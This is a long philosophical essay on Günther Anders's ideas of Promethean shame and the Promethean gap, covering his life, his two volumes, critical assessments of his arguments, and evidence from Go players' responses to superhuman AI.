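# Promethean Shame and the Promethean Gap: Günther Anders on Humans and What They Make

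## Günther Anders and The Obsolescence of the Human

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-Jewish philosopher and writer who spent most of his career on the relation between human beings and the machines they build. He was also a leading figure in the European movement against nuclear weapons. His main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of the Human*), was published in two volumes in 1956 and 1980. For a long time, English-speaking readers knew him mostly as Martin Heidegger's student, Walter Benjamin's cousin and Hannah Arendt's first husband. Dawsey (2026) notes in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* that this has changed over the last decade, largely because of worries about climate, high-tech warfare and artificial intelligence.

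The two most important concepts in the 1956 volume are Promethean shame and the Promethean gap. The first is the shame people feel when faced with the high quality of manufactured things, and at having been born rather than made. The second is the distance between what humans can produce and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for.

Promethean shame and the Promethean gap involve different comparisons, though readers often confuse them. Shame arises when people compare themselves with a product, such as a machine that is faster and more exact than they are. The gap is between human capacities, since people can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture or mourn what it would do. Either can therefore occur without the other. A clerk may feel clumsy beside an adding machine that threatens nobody, and a bomber crew may destroy a city without feeling inferior to their aircraft.

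Anders himself did not fully separate the Promethean gap from Promethean shame. He counted the mismatch between the manufactured device and the human body as one of the gaps, though it looks much like the source of shame. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, blurs the distinction further by explaining the gap as a confusion of creator and creation, which is really a description of shame.

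### Exile, factory work and the bomb

Anders grew up as Günther Stern in Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland, the son of the psychologists Clara and William Stern. He took his doctorate in 1923 under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, whose followers try to describe how things appear in experience before they explain them. He also studied with Heidegger, whose *Being and Time* (1927) begins from people handling everyday tools. Anders came to despise Heidegger, above all for his support of the Nazis, but he also objected to his philosophy. In a 1979 interview he said that Heidegger's tools belonged in a village workshop and that factories did not yet appear in the book. One could read much of Anders's later philosophy as an attempt to extend Heidegger's analysis of tools such as the hammer to the assembly line and the television set.

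Anders was interested in shame before he turned to machines. In a 1929 lecture, which he later reworked for publication in French, he described the shame of a being that discovers it did not bring itself into existence. He afterwards added the idea that people feel ashamed in front of the machines they make.

He fled to Paris in 1933, after the Reichstag fire, and moved to the United States in 1936. By then he had begun to sign his work "Anders", which means "different". In California he took odd jobs, some in factories. His English translator, Christopher John Müller, told Rhys Tranter in a 2016 interview that these jobs shaped his thinking, especially about the extreme division of labour and the chains that separate a worker from the end product. Promethean shame and the Promethean gap both have roots in this work. Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, traces the shame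 in the book to his own experience of the assembly line, where a worker who fails to keep up is thrown back on a self that no longer knows what to do. The gap is connected to the division of labour, since somebody who performs one step in a long process has little occasion to imagine the finished product.

News of the extermination camps and of Hiroshima came in 1945. Anders wanted to write about the bomb but for a long time could not. Pollman quotes him describing his imagination, his thinking, and even his mouth and skin as "on strike". Later he made this failure his subject. If a trained philosopher who knew the facts could not comprehend them, more facts were probably not the remedy. He also came to think that Auschwitz and Hiroshima, despite their different circumstances, helped explain each other, because in both cases technology and the division of labour had spread the killing over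 many people who each did a job.

Anders returned to Europe in 1950 and settled in Vienna. After the 1956 volume he largely stopped writing theory and turned to campaigning. He travelled to Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1958 and exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, a pilot who had taken part in the Hiroshima mission. In the 1960s he turned to the war in Vietnam. He explained his move away from theory in the preface to *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*, dated June 1979. With humanity in real danger of destruction, he had thought it a luxury to treat the danger as merely theoretical. He wrote that he had since returned to theory because he was too old for anything else.

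### The two volumes

Anders told his friend the philosopher Herbert Marcuse that the 1956 book was "cobbled together", and at first it reads that way. It consists of four essays, several of which he had written or begun in America. "On Promethean Shame" is about people in front of machines. "The World as Phantom and Matrix" is about radio and television, which bring a ready-made picture of the world into the home. "Being without Time" interprets Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, in which two tramps wait for a man who never comes. The last essay, on the hydrogen bomb, introduces what Anders called apocalypse blindness, people's inability to grasp or fear a possible end of humanity even when they know about it. The chapters listed by MNG Bookshop for this essay include "The Human Is Smaller Than Itself", one on developing the moral imagination and another on the historical roots of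 apocalypse blindness.

They share the idea that people fall behind what they have made. *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume I, Part Two*, the essay on broadcasting, opens with a parable that illustrates this. A king dislikes his son's habit of wandering off the main roads and forming his own opinions, so he gives him a carriage and horses. The king tells his son that he no longer needs to walk, but means that he is no longer allowed to. Eventually the son can no longer walk at all.

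Pollman finds the same lag in three of the essays, where it affects imagination, feeling and responsibility. The Beckett essay fits less easily. She connects it to the others through time. Anders read Beckett's play as a fable about people who have dropped out of history, and she finds that theme implicit throughout the book. This seems right, but the link is loose, and readers could follow both Promethean concepts without the Beckett essay.

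*Antiquiertheit*, the word in the German title translated as "obsolescence," literally means "antiquatedness" and sounds old-fashioned even in German. "Obsolescence" reads better in English but suggests a worker whose job has gone to a machine, and Anders meant something wider. For him, people are obsolete when they are out of date relative to their own products, whether or not anything has replaced them. Political Theology's *Promethean Speculations* observes that we normally call a thing obsolete once it has stopped serving human purposes. Anders reversed this and measured the human being against the world of things.

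In the second volume, subtitled *On the Destruction of Life in the Epoch of the Third Industrial Revolution*, Anders called nearly everything obsolete, including work, history, freedom and death. Its boldest claim is that technology has become the subject of history, by which he meant that technical development now sets the course of events and people go along with it as "co-historical" beings. He also thought that industrial society had adopted a new commandment, that whatever can be made must be made. While revising these essays, which he had written over decades, he noticed that nearly all of them were variations on one theme, the mismatch between our faculties that he called the Promethean gap. He planned a third volume but never published it as such.

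English readers got all this slowly and in pieces. According to a website on Anders at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the magazine *Dissent* printed shortened versions of the broadcasting and bomb essays in 1956, and a shortened Beckett essay followed in 1965. Müller published the shame essay in 2016 in his book *Prometheanism*. The University of Minnesota Press published his translation of the whole first volume, which he edited with Christian Dries, in December 2025. The second volume has an unofficial English version, *The obsolescence of man* (2015), on the website libcom. The translator worked from a Spanish edition, so the exact wording deserves some caution.

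Translators have also disagreed over the key term, *prometheisches Gefälle*. A *Gefälle* is a slope or a drop, and English writers have used "gap", "gradient" and "discrepancy" for it.

Some readers came to the 2025 translation with artificial intelligence in mind. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) ranked Anders's analysis, which dates from the age of early television, above anything now being written on AI, and added that he was no nostalgist. Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) reprints the publisher's description, which explains Promethean shame as a sense of "unease" at superior inventions. That word is too mild, because shame also makes people want to hide.

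### Prometheus without Zeus

In Hesiod's *Theogony*, a Greek poem from around the eighth or seventh century BC, the Titan Prometheus tricks Zeus into choosing the worse of two gifts, then steals fire from Olympus and gives it to humans. Zeus has him chained to a rock, where an eagle eats his liver every day and the liver grows back every night, until Heracles frees him. Goethe and Shelley made Prometheus a heroic rebel who takes from the gods what humanity needs. Anders knew this tradition well and named Ibsen and Sartre as later members of it. Dawsey notes that he left out Marx, a significant omission.

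Fuchs interprets the fire as technical progress and the punishment as its destructive side. This is a natural reading of Hesiod, but the young Anders was drawn to a different version, which *Promethean Speculations* traces to Aeschylus. There the older gods have left the human being unfinished, Zeus intends to wipe the creature out, and Prometheus saves it because he sees room for improvement. Anders even wrote his own variant for his novel *The Molussian Catacomb*. His gods are bakers of worlds who grow bored when everything is complete, and so they add one last creature, which they knead and never put in the oven. (From this he developed his negative anthropology, the view that humans are defined by having no fixed nature or place in the world.)

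After 1945, Anders cast humanity itself as the Titan. On Dawsey's account, his Prometheus is a purely tragic figure, part god and part human, whose trouble comes from the distance between the two parts rather than from a jealous Zeus, as in the heroic version. People can now do what only gods could do in the old stories, but they still feel and imagine at the old scale. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* quotes his line that we cannot "live up to the Prometheus in us". He also said that the first Titans were the first dwarfs, because they were the first beings who could cause their own extinction as a group.

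Anders also described how Promethean pride, the pride of the maker, becomes Promethean shame. An artisan can look at a finished table and see what he is capable of. But hardly anyone today makes the things they live among, and most people first see them in a shop, as goods they can or cannot afford. Desperado Philosophy quotes Anders as saying that such products are more likely to prove a person's insufficiency than his power.

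### Treating people as things

Reification means treating people, including oneself, as things. An employer who lists workers in the accounts alongside coal and lathes reifies them, and a worker who thinks of himself as hours for sale reifies himself. The idea comes from Marx, who argued that in a market people see commodities and prices and lose sight of the labour and social relations behind them. In the 1920s, the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács extended this idea from goods to consciousness as a whole.

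Anders dedicated the 1956 volume to his father, William Stern, who had defended the distinction between persons and things against a psychology that ignored it. Stern believed that the confusion was a scientific mistake, but Anders thought it came from how people treat one another. He wrote that his father learned this only when the Nazis drove him out of Germany. The shame essay goes further than Marx and Lukács, who regarded reification as an injury. Anders suspected that people had started to want it, and to feel embarrassed at *not* being things.

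Scholars disagree about whether Anders was still a Marxist at this point. Fuchs treats him as a critic of capitalism who saw society and technology as shaping each other. Dawsey is more suspicious. In the shame essay, Anders seems to trace the sickness to mechanization, and Dawsey asks what has become of profit, competition and the people who own the machines. Anders had an answer for the bomb. He thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one, which is hard to dispute because the bomb would kill both classes. This answer works much less well for the assembly line, where some people set the pace and others have to keep up, so Dawsey's objection is strongest against what Anders says about shame.

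### Exaggeration on purpose

Anders called his work "occasional philosophy" (*Gelegenheitsphilosophie*). He started from a particular experience, such as work on a production line or a crowd in a sports stadium, and compared the method to painting outdoors. The shame essay starts from a 1942 diary entry about a companion who, at an exhibition of machines in California, lowered his eyes and put his hands behind his back. Anders moves quickly from this one man's gesture to the condition of the human being in the industrial age.

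Anders admitted that he exaggerated. In the interview, Müller recounts that Anders defended this by comparing it to enlarging a virus a million times on a screen, which makes its danger visible for the first time.

The microscope analogy is good up to a point, since some things are too small or too familiar to notice at their normal size. But a microscope has a known magnification and cannot show a virus that is not on the slide, whereas a gifted writer can make readers see something that is not there. An enlarged picture also doesn't show how many people are infected. It therefore helps to separate two kinds of claim in Anders's larger statements. The first describes a pattern, for instance that a person watching a very precise machine may feel exposed and want to hide, and a single well-observed case can make that plausible. The second is about extent, and a diary entry cannot establish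 that people in general now relate to their products this way.

Anders's claims about the Promethean gap depend less on exaggeration. A hydrogen bomb can kill more people than anyone can picture one by one. But he risks overstatement when he moves from "nobody can picture this" to "nobody can respond to it properly".

Academic philosophers in 1956 found the book not philosophical enough. Political Theology's *Günther Anders as Prophet* replies that contemporaries always dismiss prophets for a lack of rigour and recognise them only much later. That may be so, but contemporaries dismiss cranks for the same reason, and the reply gives no way to tell the two apart in advance. Anders took some comfort in finding that essays he had written decades apart never contradicted each other. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a writer who keeps returning to one theme will usually be consistent.

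In a footnote to the 1979 preface, Anders concedes that North Vietnam's victory contradicted his conviction that the technocracy had already won. He then calls the victory "dialectical", arguing that the United States had kept its supremacy and could regard its defeat with indifference, while the winners had been unable to use their victory. He may have been right, but within a few lines he had turned what looked like a clear counterexample into a confirmation. Readers of the shame essay therefore have reason to ask what he would have accepted as evidence against it.

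## The concept of Promethean shame

### The exhibition of machines

In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, Anders (1956) reports from his diary that on 11 March 1942 he and a companion he calls T. took a guided tour of a new technical exhibition in California. T. behaved so oddly that Anders soon stopped looking at the machines and watched him instead. Whenever one of the more complicated exhibits began to run, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He also kept his hands behind his back, and to Anders he seemed ashamed of having brought such heavy, clumsy and obsolete tools into such refined company. T. said nothing for the whole tour and spoke again only long after they had left.

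Anders then took back the words "as if", which he thought too timid. T. really was ashamed, as his ancestors would have been in front of people of rank. Anders believed he had found a motive for shame that had not existed before. He named it Promethean shame and defined it as shame at the "humiliatingly high quality" of things people have made.

This scene is thin evidence. T. never explained himself, and plenty of people put their hands behind their backs at exhibitions, where visitors mustn't touch anything. He may have been bored or awed. The scene is more useful as an illustration of what Anders meant, because T. looked away from the machines, whereas someone who simply admired them would have kept looking.

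In the same entry Anders concluded that the basic flaw T. was ashamed of was his origin. Engineers had calculated the machines down to the last detail, whereas T. owed his existence to conception and birth, a very old process that nobody had calculated. Because he thought poorly of that process, he also thought poorly of himself as its result.

### Who is ashamed, of what, and before whom

Anders defines shame in general only late in the essay, as an act in which a person turns towards himself and fails. A man who is ashamed of his stammer, for example, has to admit that the stammer is his, but he never chose it and does not recognise himself in it. He finds that he is this person and also that he is not. He cannot resolve this contradiction, so the shame never finishes and sinks into a state of disorientation that keeps seeming to start again. Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, describes Promethean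 shame as a new and spreading mood, but "mood" is too calm a word, since Anders expressly says that shame does not settle into one.

For Anders, shame also has two objects at once, the ashamed person's flaw and an authority in whose presence he has it. Anders calls the relation to this authority *coram*, Latin for "before". The authority is unwelcome, so the ashamed person attends to it mainly by trying to get out of its sight.

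With these pieces one can set out the argument about T. step by step:

1. People feel shame when they find a flaw in themselves that they can neither disown nor regard as their own doing, and when they find it before an authority whose standards they accept.
2. T. accepts the machines as such an authority and thinks of them as a higher class of being.
3. By the standards of machines, T. is inexact, hard to alter and quick to perish.
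4. All these defects come from the fact that his parents begot him and no engineer designed him.
5. T. cannot get rid of this fact, because he cannot stop being the person it is true of.

It follows that T. is ashamed, before the machines, of having been born.

The third step is easy to grant, because one can always choose measures on which machines win, but the second is much harder. Losing to a calculator at arithmetic gives nobody a reason to feel lower in rank unless he already believes that a being's worth depends on calculating. Anders saw that he had to explain why someone would accept such a standard. He called it desertion, meaning that T. has gone over to the devices' side and despises himself as they would despise him if they could.

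Anders also places this desertion in a history of reification. At first other people treat a man as a thing. Later he accepts that things are superior and approves of becoming one. In the end his approval is so habitual that he no longer judges himself by the standards of things but simply feels inferior. T. has reached this last stage. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* finds the same change in people's dealings with AI, where they now judge themselves inadequate by the standards of speed, scale and efficiency.

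This account describes the desertion but does not explain why anyone deserts. Toscano, in *The Promethean Gap*, suggests supplementing Anders with Marx, who argued that under capitalism machinery tends to take up a growing share of investment compared with living labour. On this view, workers are pressed to meet the machine's standards as well as drawn to them. A firm that has paid for expensive equipment has reason to make its staff keep up with it, and a worker who hears every day that he is too slow may come to believe it. This explains what happens on an assembly line well, but it fits T. less well, who was on a day out rather than at work.

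### Is it really pride?

When Anders read his diary entries to other people, some objected that the idea was absurd, because we built the machines and would naturally be proud of them. Anders asked who "we" were. He argued that a few researchers and inventors could honestly say they had built the machines, but 99 per cent of his contemporaries had not, and found them strange. Even the workers who had made them could see no trace of themselves in the finished product. In the wording that Desperado Philosophy reprints, when a person first sees a computing machine at work, it "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame".

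This is a fair reply to the objection, but it weakens Anders's account. His definition refers to things that people have made *themselves*, and much of the drama in his account comes from that word. He pictures a Prometheus whose victory was too complete and who now stands among his machines as their court dwarf, asking "Who am I anyway?" If 99 per cent of people did not make the machines, then 99 per cent of the ashamed are not in this position, because somebody else made what outshines them. The definition still holds if "themselves" means humanity as a whole, so that the species makes the machines and the individual feels the shame. But that is much less of a paradox, since it is not strange to feel small beside a stranger's achievement.

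One might also suspect that the wish to be a product comes from pride. The self-made man of the nineteenth century wanted to owe everything to himself, and a person who would rather have been manufactured than born could have the same ambition. Anders's early account of shame, in which Historical Materialism identifies a "shame of origin", gives this suspicion some support, since a being ashamed of not having created itself seems to wish that it had.

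By 1942 Anders had changed the complaint. T. minds that he was not manufactured, unlike the things around him, which are better for having been made. He does not mind owing his existence to God or nature. Coming from a factory would delight him, but it would not make a rebel against his creator any happier, because the rebel would still owe his existence to another.

Anders compared T.'s mistake to one that Augustine condemned in the *Confessions*, where people give a created thing the honour they owe to its creator. In T.'s case the slighted creator is the human being, so T.'s fault is self-abasement, not pride. In a legend Anders invented to illustrate this, the god Bamba made a range of mountains, felt ashamed that he was not one of them, and has stayed invisible ever since.

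### Shame without an onlooker

Anders thought the strongest objection was that people feel real shame only before somebody whose gaze they fear. Machines have no eyes, so they cannot notice that T. is clumsy, let alone condemn him for it. On this view, saying that a good machine "puts people to shame" is only a figure of speech, and people are not actually ashamed before it.

Political Theology regards the missing onlooker as what is new about Promethean shame, since a person can feel it with no human or god watching. This mostly restates the puzzle. Anders's idea of desertion suggests a better answer. T. has adopted the machines' standards, so he can be his own onlooker. People do this all the time, for instance when they blush alone in the kitchen over something they said ten years ago.

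If this is right, "before the machine" means "by the machine's measure", and T. is ashamed before an internal judge. He presumably acquired this judge from other people, such as teachers, employers and advertisers, who told him what counts as a good performance. The word "shame" then applies literally, but the machines are somewhat less important.

Other listeners told Anders that they had never observed such shame. He replied that this was to be expected, because people who feel ashamed before a thing are usually alone, and ashamed people hide. They also become ashamed of being ashamed, because visible shame draws attention to the flaw. They cover it up with indifference or brazenness, like a man who wears a torn coat so confidently that nobody dares to notice the tear.

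The idea that shame can hide behind swagger is psychologically plausible, since some people get loud when they are embarrassed. It is risky as part of a theory, because both silence and swagger then count as signs of shame. The Italian Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti is a good test case. In 1911 he called for the fusion of man and motor and imagined that future aviators would grow a sort of prow from the breastbone. Toscano follows the art historian Christine Poggi in seeing fear behind the bombast, above all fear of the industrial city and of Marinetti's own vulnerable body. Anders could have interpreted the same bombast as disguised shame.

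I think this would be a mistake, and Toscano's own description shows why.

Marinetti's aviator wants to be exceptional and rides a single dangerous machine as if it were a wild animal, whereas T. wants to be as regular and exact as any other appliance. People can therefore long to merge with machines without feeling Promethean shame.

### A body that nobody can redesign

Anders says a full list of human deficiencies would be endless, because it would have to match the virtues of every existing and possible device. He discusses two at length, and the first is the body.

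An American air force instructor once told his cadets that the human being, as nature had produced him, was a "faulty construction". He may have been joking, but Anders took the remark seriously. Only somebody who already sees people as equipment can call them badly constructed. The instructor was thinking of a man as a component that had to fit into an aircraft and did not, rather than comparing him with a machine as one might compare a runner with a car.

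Anders has the instructor argue that things are free and the human being is stubborn, which reverses the obvious consolation that machines are rigid and people are alive, adaptable and free. Engineers alter their products every day, while the rocket builder has practically the same body as the cave dweller. If Icarus fell today, it would be because he himself failed, not the wax in his wings.

This comparison is uneven because it sets a series of aircraft models against a single pilot. An individual aircraft is as fixed as an individual pilot. Across generations, people have changed a great deal too, since each generation learns to do things the last one could not. Learning has little effect, however, on how much acceleration a body can stand before it blacks out. Anders's argument is sound for physical limits of this kind, which were the ones that mattered to the instructor, but it is weaker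 as a general claim about human rigidity.

### Human engineering

People try to correct their faulty construction by adapting their bodies and minds to the requirements of machines, which Anders calls by the English phrase "human engineering." If a device has to operate in extreme cold, its future operator trains in an icing installation. Low-pressure chambers and centrifuges prepare operators for other conditions. The experimenters look for the limit of what the body can just bear, train the body until this becomes tolerable, then push the limit a little further and begin again.

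Anders compared these trials to the puberty rites by which some peoples admit the young to the community of adults, except that here the devices are the adults. He also thought that the trials reversed the usual order of economics, in which people have the demands, even when advertisers manufacture them. In human engineering, the device has the need and the person offers his body to meet it. What a machine *could* do if its operator held out becomes something it *ought* to do, and the person who holds it back feels at fault.

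The finished trainee can carry out one particular movement at a certain altitude and speed, within a certain reaction time. The engineers tolerate the rest of him as an unavoidable by-product.

Anders insisted that he had nothing against altering the body as such. Nature changes species too, he pointed out, and something is not good just because it exists. Whether he could say this and still complain of dehumanisation depends on what he thought a human being was. He objected to people altering themselves for the sake of their devices, with the devices as the model. He called this attitude *hybride Demut*, roughly "hubristic humility". It is humble because the person submits to a machine, and presumptuous because doing so means claiming a right to remake a human being. Anders thought many religions condemn suicide on similar grounds, as a self-abasement that the person has no authority to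 carry out.

The description is powerful but one-sided. In American aviation of the 1940s and 1950s, "human engineering" also referred to the opposite kind of work, in which psychologists redesigned controls and displays so that ordinary pilots could use them. A cadet's centrifuge training shows that he is adapting to a machine, but not that he is ashamed in front of it, since he may only want to survive his next flight.

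### Spare men

The second deficiency is that people perish and nobody can replace them. Products wear out too, and manufacturers often plan how soon. But when a light bulb burns out, its owner screws in another of the same model, and Anders suggests that in a sense the old bulb lives on in the new one. He calls this "industrial Platonism". Plato taught that particular things are imperfect copies of eternal Forms, so the Form of the horse outlasts every horse. In a factory the blueprint takes the place of the Form, and a bulb is "immortal" for as long as the company keeps making that model.

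His best example of how destroying a copy does not destroy the model is the Nazi book burning of 1933. Texts were lost when the library of Alexandria burned, but each of the thousands of pages burned in 1933 had hundreds or thousands of copies elsewhere, and the books are still in print. Anders used the example only to make this point, and he knew that the fire was an omen of worse to come.

A human being has no model to fall back on. About ten years before he wrote the essay, Anders visited a dying man in a Californian hospital. The man asked whether the doctors could preserve people like fruit, then remarked that there were no "spare men" in stock either. His last words were "Isn't it a shame?" Anders tells this story to prove that he means the real emotion of shame, not a metaphor.

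The patient's remark proves less than Anders thought. In ordinary English, "isn't it a shame" means "isn't it a pity", and people say it about the weather. The rest of the remark is a complaint that light bulbs get something he doesn't, which sounds more like envy. Envy concerns what someone else has, and an envious person would often feel better if the other lost it. Shame concerns what one is. If every machine in the exhibition had broken down, an envious visitor would have cheered up, but T., who had adopted the machines' standards as his own, would still have thought his hands clumsy. The patient may have been envious or ashamed, or he may simply have been afraid of dying and expressed that fear through the objects he knew. Anders himself admits that this "malaise of uniqueness" is closely related to the fear of death.

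Anders accepts that modern people are already replaceable from the point of view of firms and armies, which swap them all the time, but not from their own. A person's replacement can do the same job and say "I am I" in the same words, but he will be talking about himself. Humanists treasured this fact, but Anders claims that people have begun to experience it as a disadvantage.

In an essay for the Hannah Arendt Center, Babette Babich reads Anders as a dark forerunner of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to people merging with digital technology. A backup copy of the mind is more or less what the patient was asking for. But if Anders is right about replacements, the copy's "I" would refer to the copy, and the patient would still die.

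### The craving for images

Anders argues that people make do with pictures because they cannot have spare bodies. He coined the word "iconomania" for the modern craving for photographs, films and posters, and thought one of its main causes was the wish to escape being unique. Someone who is photographed becomes a reproduced product, at least as an image. Film stars have gone furthest in this, because they exist in thousands of copies that always look young and remain after the stars die. Anders saw no difference in principle between such a star and a brand of nail polish, and found it natural that each should advertise the other.

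Anders then concedes that pictures are only a substitute, because the person in them remains a single person, and that it would be a "philosophical exaggeration" to say that everybody wants to exist in many copies. In his view, people want to be rid of their uniqueness in the way they want not to die. They reject their present condition without a clear idea of the alternative. This makes the theory more believable but also much more modest, since a vague unease about being irreplaceable is far weaker than a wish to be as replaceable as a light bulb.

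People may also take photographs for the opposite reason. Parents take hundreds of pictures of a child because she will be three years old only once. They are holding on to something they know they cannot replace, and they value it for that reason.

### Make-up

Anders used women's make-up as an everyday example of people approving of their own reification. His "girls" would not go out with bare fingernails. In his view, nails became presentable only when they had the same dead, polished finish as the tools the fingers handled, as though they too were manufactured. The word "naked" had therefore come to mean a body that nobody had worked on, even if it was clothed. A woman in a bikini need not feel naked if she had the right finish.

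Carl Trueman, who reviewed the English translation for Public Discourse in March 2026, thinks Anders overstates his case here. He accepts that people sometimes sell themselves as consumer goods, as in prostitution and pornography, but argues that a woman who wants to look attractive to someone she loves has not turned herself into a trinket for sale. He suspects the influence of Lukács and says Anders assumes, without proof, that erotic attraction works like a market.

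Part of this misses Anders's point, which is that the women want to look *made*, and a thing can look made without being for sale. But Trueman's simpler explanation covers the same facts, and Anders gives no reason to prefer his own. People painted their faces thousands of years before there were factories, so machines cannot explain why women wear make-up in the first place. At most they could explain a taste for a hard, glossy finish that looks the same on everyone. A fashion for the natural look might seem to count against even that, though Anders could reply that it takes a lot of work to achieve. The example is memorable, but it supports his theory only for readers who already accept it.

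### Alienation, rebellion and wounded pride

Promethean shame resembles several better-known ideas, including Marx's concept of alienation. Marx's alienated worker makes things that belong to somebody else, by a process he does not control, and his own work confronts him as a foreign power. He can be angry at being robbed without thinking less of himself. The factory hand in Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times* (1936), whom Political Theology uses to illustrate Promethean shame, is alienated as soon as he starts tightening bolts for his employer. He is ashamed only if he blames his own hands, rather than the conveyor belt, when he can't keep up.

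Anders thought that this changed what people regard as misery. Marx had been appalled that the conditions of work use the worker, when the worker should use them. Anders's contemporaries were instead upset to discover limits on how far they could be used. This matters politically because a worker who is ashamed rather than alienated is likely to blame himself and seek training instead of holding a grievance against his employer.

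Hannah Arendt came close to the subject in the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958). She describes a future man who rebels against human existence as it has been given to him and wants to exchange it for something he has made himself. Arendt's rebel and T. both reject what birth has given them, but the rebel wants to be master of his own life, while T. would be content to be well made by anyone. For Arendt, people can start something new because each of them is born a newcomer, whereas T. sees his birth only as an inferior method of production. Babich's essay for the Hannah Arendt Center touches on this contrast.

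Discussions of humanity's injured self-esteem usually cite Freud, who in a 1917 essay listed three blows that science had dealt to human self-love. Copernicus showed that the earth was not the centre of the universe, Darwin that people shared ancestors with the apes, and psychoanalysis that the ego was not master in its own house. According to a Bloomberg column that Mint carried in 2026, the German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski has added AI as a fourth, in a book called *Die vierte Kränkung* ("The Fourth Blow"). On this view, intelligence can no longer be what makes humans special, because machines made of dead matter will outdo people at many or all intellectual tasks. This blow hurts more than the others because people built the machines themselves.

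That last remark is very close to Anders. Still, a blow to pride need not produce shame. Someone who learns that the earth goes round the sun may feel less important, but he does not wish to be the sun. Freud's injuries come from learning the truth about one's position, and people can get over them by claiming less importance for themselves. Promethean shame requires a rival whose qualities one wants, and it lasts as long as one accepts the rival's standards.

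The difference matters for Safranski's remedy. He says that people were wrong to pride themselves on intelligence, and that what distinguishes them is spirit (*Geist*), an inner life in which they suffer, hope and fear. AI, he says, has only "dead spirit". The columnist objects that Safranski cannot know that AI will never become conscious. Anders's account suggests a different problem, which is that T. already knows he is alive and the machines are not, and sees this as his flaw. The air force instructor has already rejected the same consolation. Safranski can comfort people who still believe that being alive is an advantage, but those people do not suffer from Promethean shame.

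Babich has also described Promethean shame as technological *ressentiment*. Nietzsche used *ressentiment* for the grudge of people who are too weak to strike back at the strong and take their revenge by calling strength evil. The description partly fits, since T. cannot do anything about his inferiority and it eats away at him. But he responds in almost the opposite way to Nietzsche's weak people, who keep their self-respect by changing the standard. T. gives up his self-respect because he accepts the standard, and any grudge he has is against himself.

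Babich develops the idea further when she discusses behaviour, taking from Anders the observation that people adapt to their technology and not the other way round. She also credits him with the argument that the Nazis needed mass meetings and mass psychology to manipulate a population, whereas people now manipulate themselves, in their own time and on devices they pay for. In her view, they thereby provide the means of their own surveillance. That may well be true, but most of it could happen without shame, since people also carry phones because they are convenient.

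## Whether people are ashamed before machines

Anders came to doubt that Promethean shame existed. In the introduction to his second volume, written in 1979, he discusses people who want their jobs back from machines, for example by replacing ticket machines with ticket agents. In a footnote, he admits that he had never come across the shame such agents might be expected to feel at doing a machine's job, and probably doing it worse. He wonders whether this shame exists at all, and whether in 1956 he had presented a postulate as a fact and strayed into "Philosophy Fiction". He adds that he might have to revoke the theory.

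Anders had two replies in case the agents felt no shame. The first was that this would itself be something to be ashamed of, because there is little honour in resigning oneself to being like a thing. The second was that even if nobody felt the emotion, there would still be shame in the English sense of the word, which he glosses as humiliation. Neither reply supports the original claim in the 1956 essay, which was about what T. actually felt at the exhibition. The first is a moral judgement about what the agents ought to feel, and the second describes a position a person can be in without noticing it.

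The footnote concerns only one group of workers and falls short of a retraction. But in the next chapter, Anders recalls the shame essay as a study of how imagination fails to keep up with production, which is the Promethean gap. By then he seems to have cared much more about the gap than about T.'s embarrassment.

### What would count as this shame

Someone outdone by a machine may be upset for reasons other than Promethean shame. Suppose a translator watches a program do her day's work in a minute and goes quiet. If she fears for her income, a guaranteed salary would cheer her up. If she minds losing her standing among translators, it would help to learn that the program outdoes all the others too. If she admires the program, she will want to see it run again. Promethean shame would remain even if she had the salary and knew the other translators were outdone, and it would make her reluctant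 to watch. She would also have to think less of herself, not just her prospects, by the program's standards of speed and exactness.

Anders's claim goes further than this, since T. was ashamed of having been born. Few people who lose to a machine will mention their birth, so requiring this would leave almost no evidence either way. A fairer test would look for a weaker form of shame, in which a person accepts the machine's standard, falls short of it and wants to hide. Finding this would support part of the theory, but the claim about birth would still rest on T. and a few similar anecdotes.

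A good experiment would have people lose at a task in private, half to a program and half to a person who performs equally well. The experimenters would pay everyone the same, then ask the losers what they thought of themselves and see whether they avoided watching the winner. The comparison with human winners is necessary because people dislike losing to anybody, and Anders's claim requires that losing to a machine hurt in a distinct way. A laboratory would capture only a few minutes of discomfort, though, whereas Anders was describing a condition people live in. Outside the laboratory, people spend years around machines, but concerns about money and reputation nearly always affect how they feel about being outperformed.

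Anders allowed that shame could be disguised as indifference or swagger, so we have to decide beforehand what would count as evidence against him. One reasonable choice is people seeking out a machine that outperforms them, studying it openly and continuing to do what it does better.

### Go players since AlphaGo

Board games are a useful case because machines clearly overtook people at them years ago. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The best programs have since become so strong that a human who plays them on equal terms will lose. On the Elo scale, which converts differences in strength into chances of winning, no human Go player has passed 3,900. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned by playing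 against itself, reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*.

If Go players had taken the machines' side as T. did, they should have seen human Go as a clumsy version of the real thing. One would then expect strong players to drift away from the game and the public to lose interest in games between people.

The public stayed interested in go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes the programs as a boon to the game, because Lee's defeat made it better known and good AI teaching tools followed. Serious players now routinely use the programs to study and to review their own games. The paper's 2024 database holds 31,559 games that 1,852 people played against each other in the years since AlphaGo. These numbers don't show whether shame drove players away, because a player who quit would leave no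 games in the database. Ruling that out would require knowing how many players quit, and why.

Professional Go players who kept competing made significantly better decisions after superhuman AI arrived. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion alternative continuations and judged each move by how it changed the player's chance of winning. Players also made moves that nobody had played before more often, and these new moves came to be associated with better decisions.

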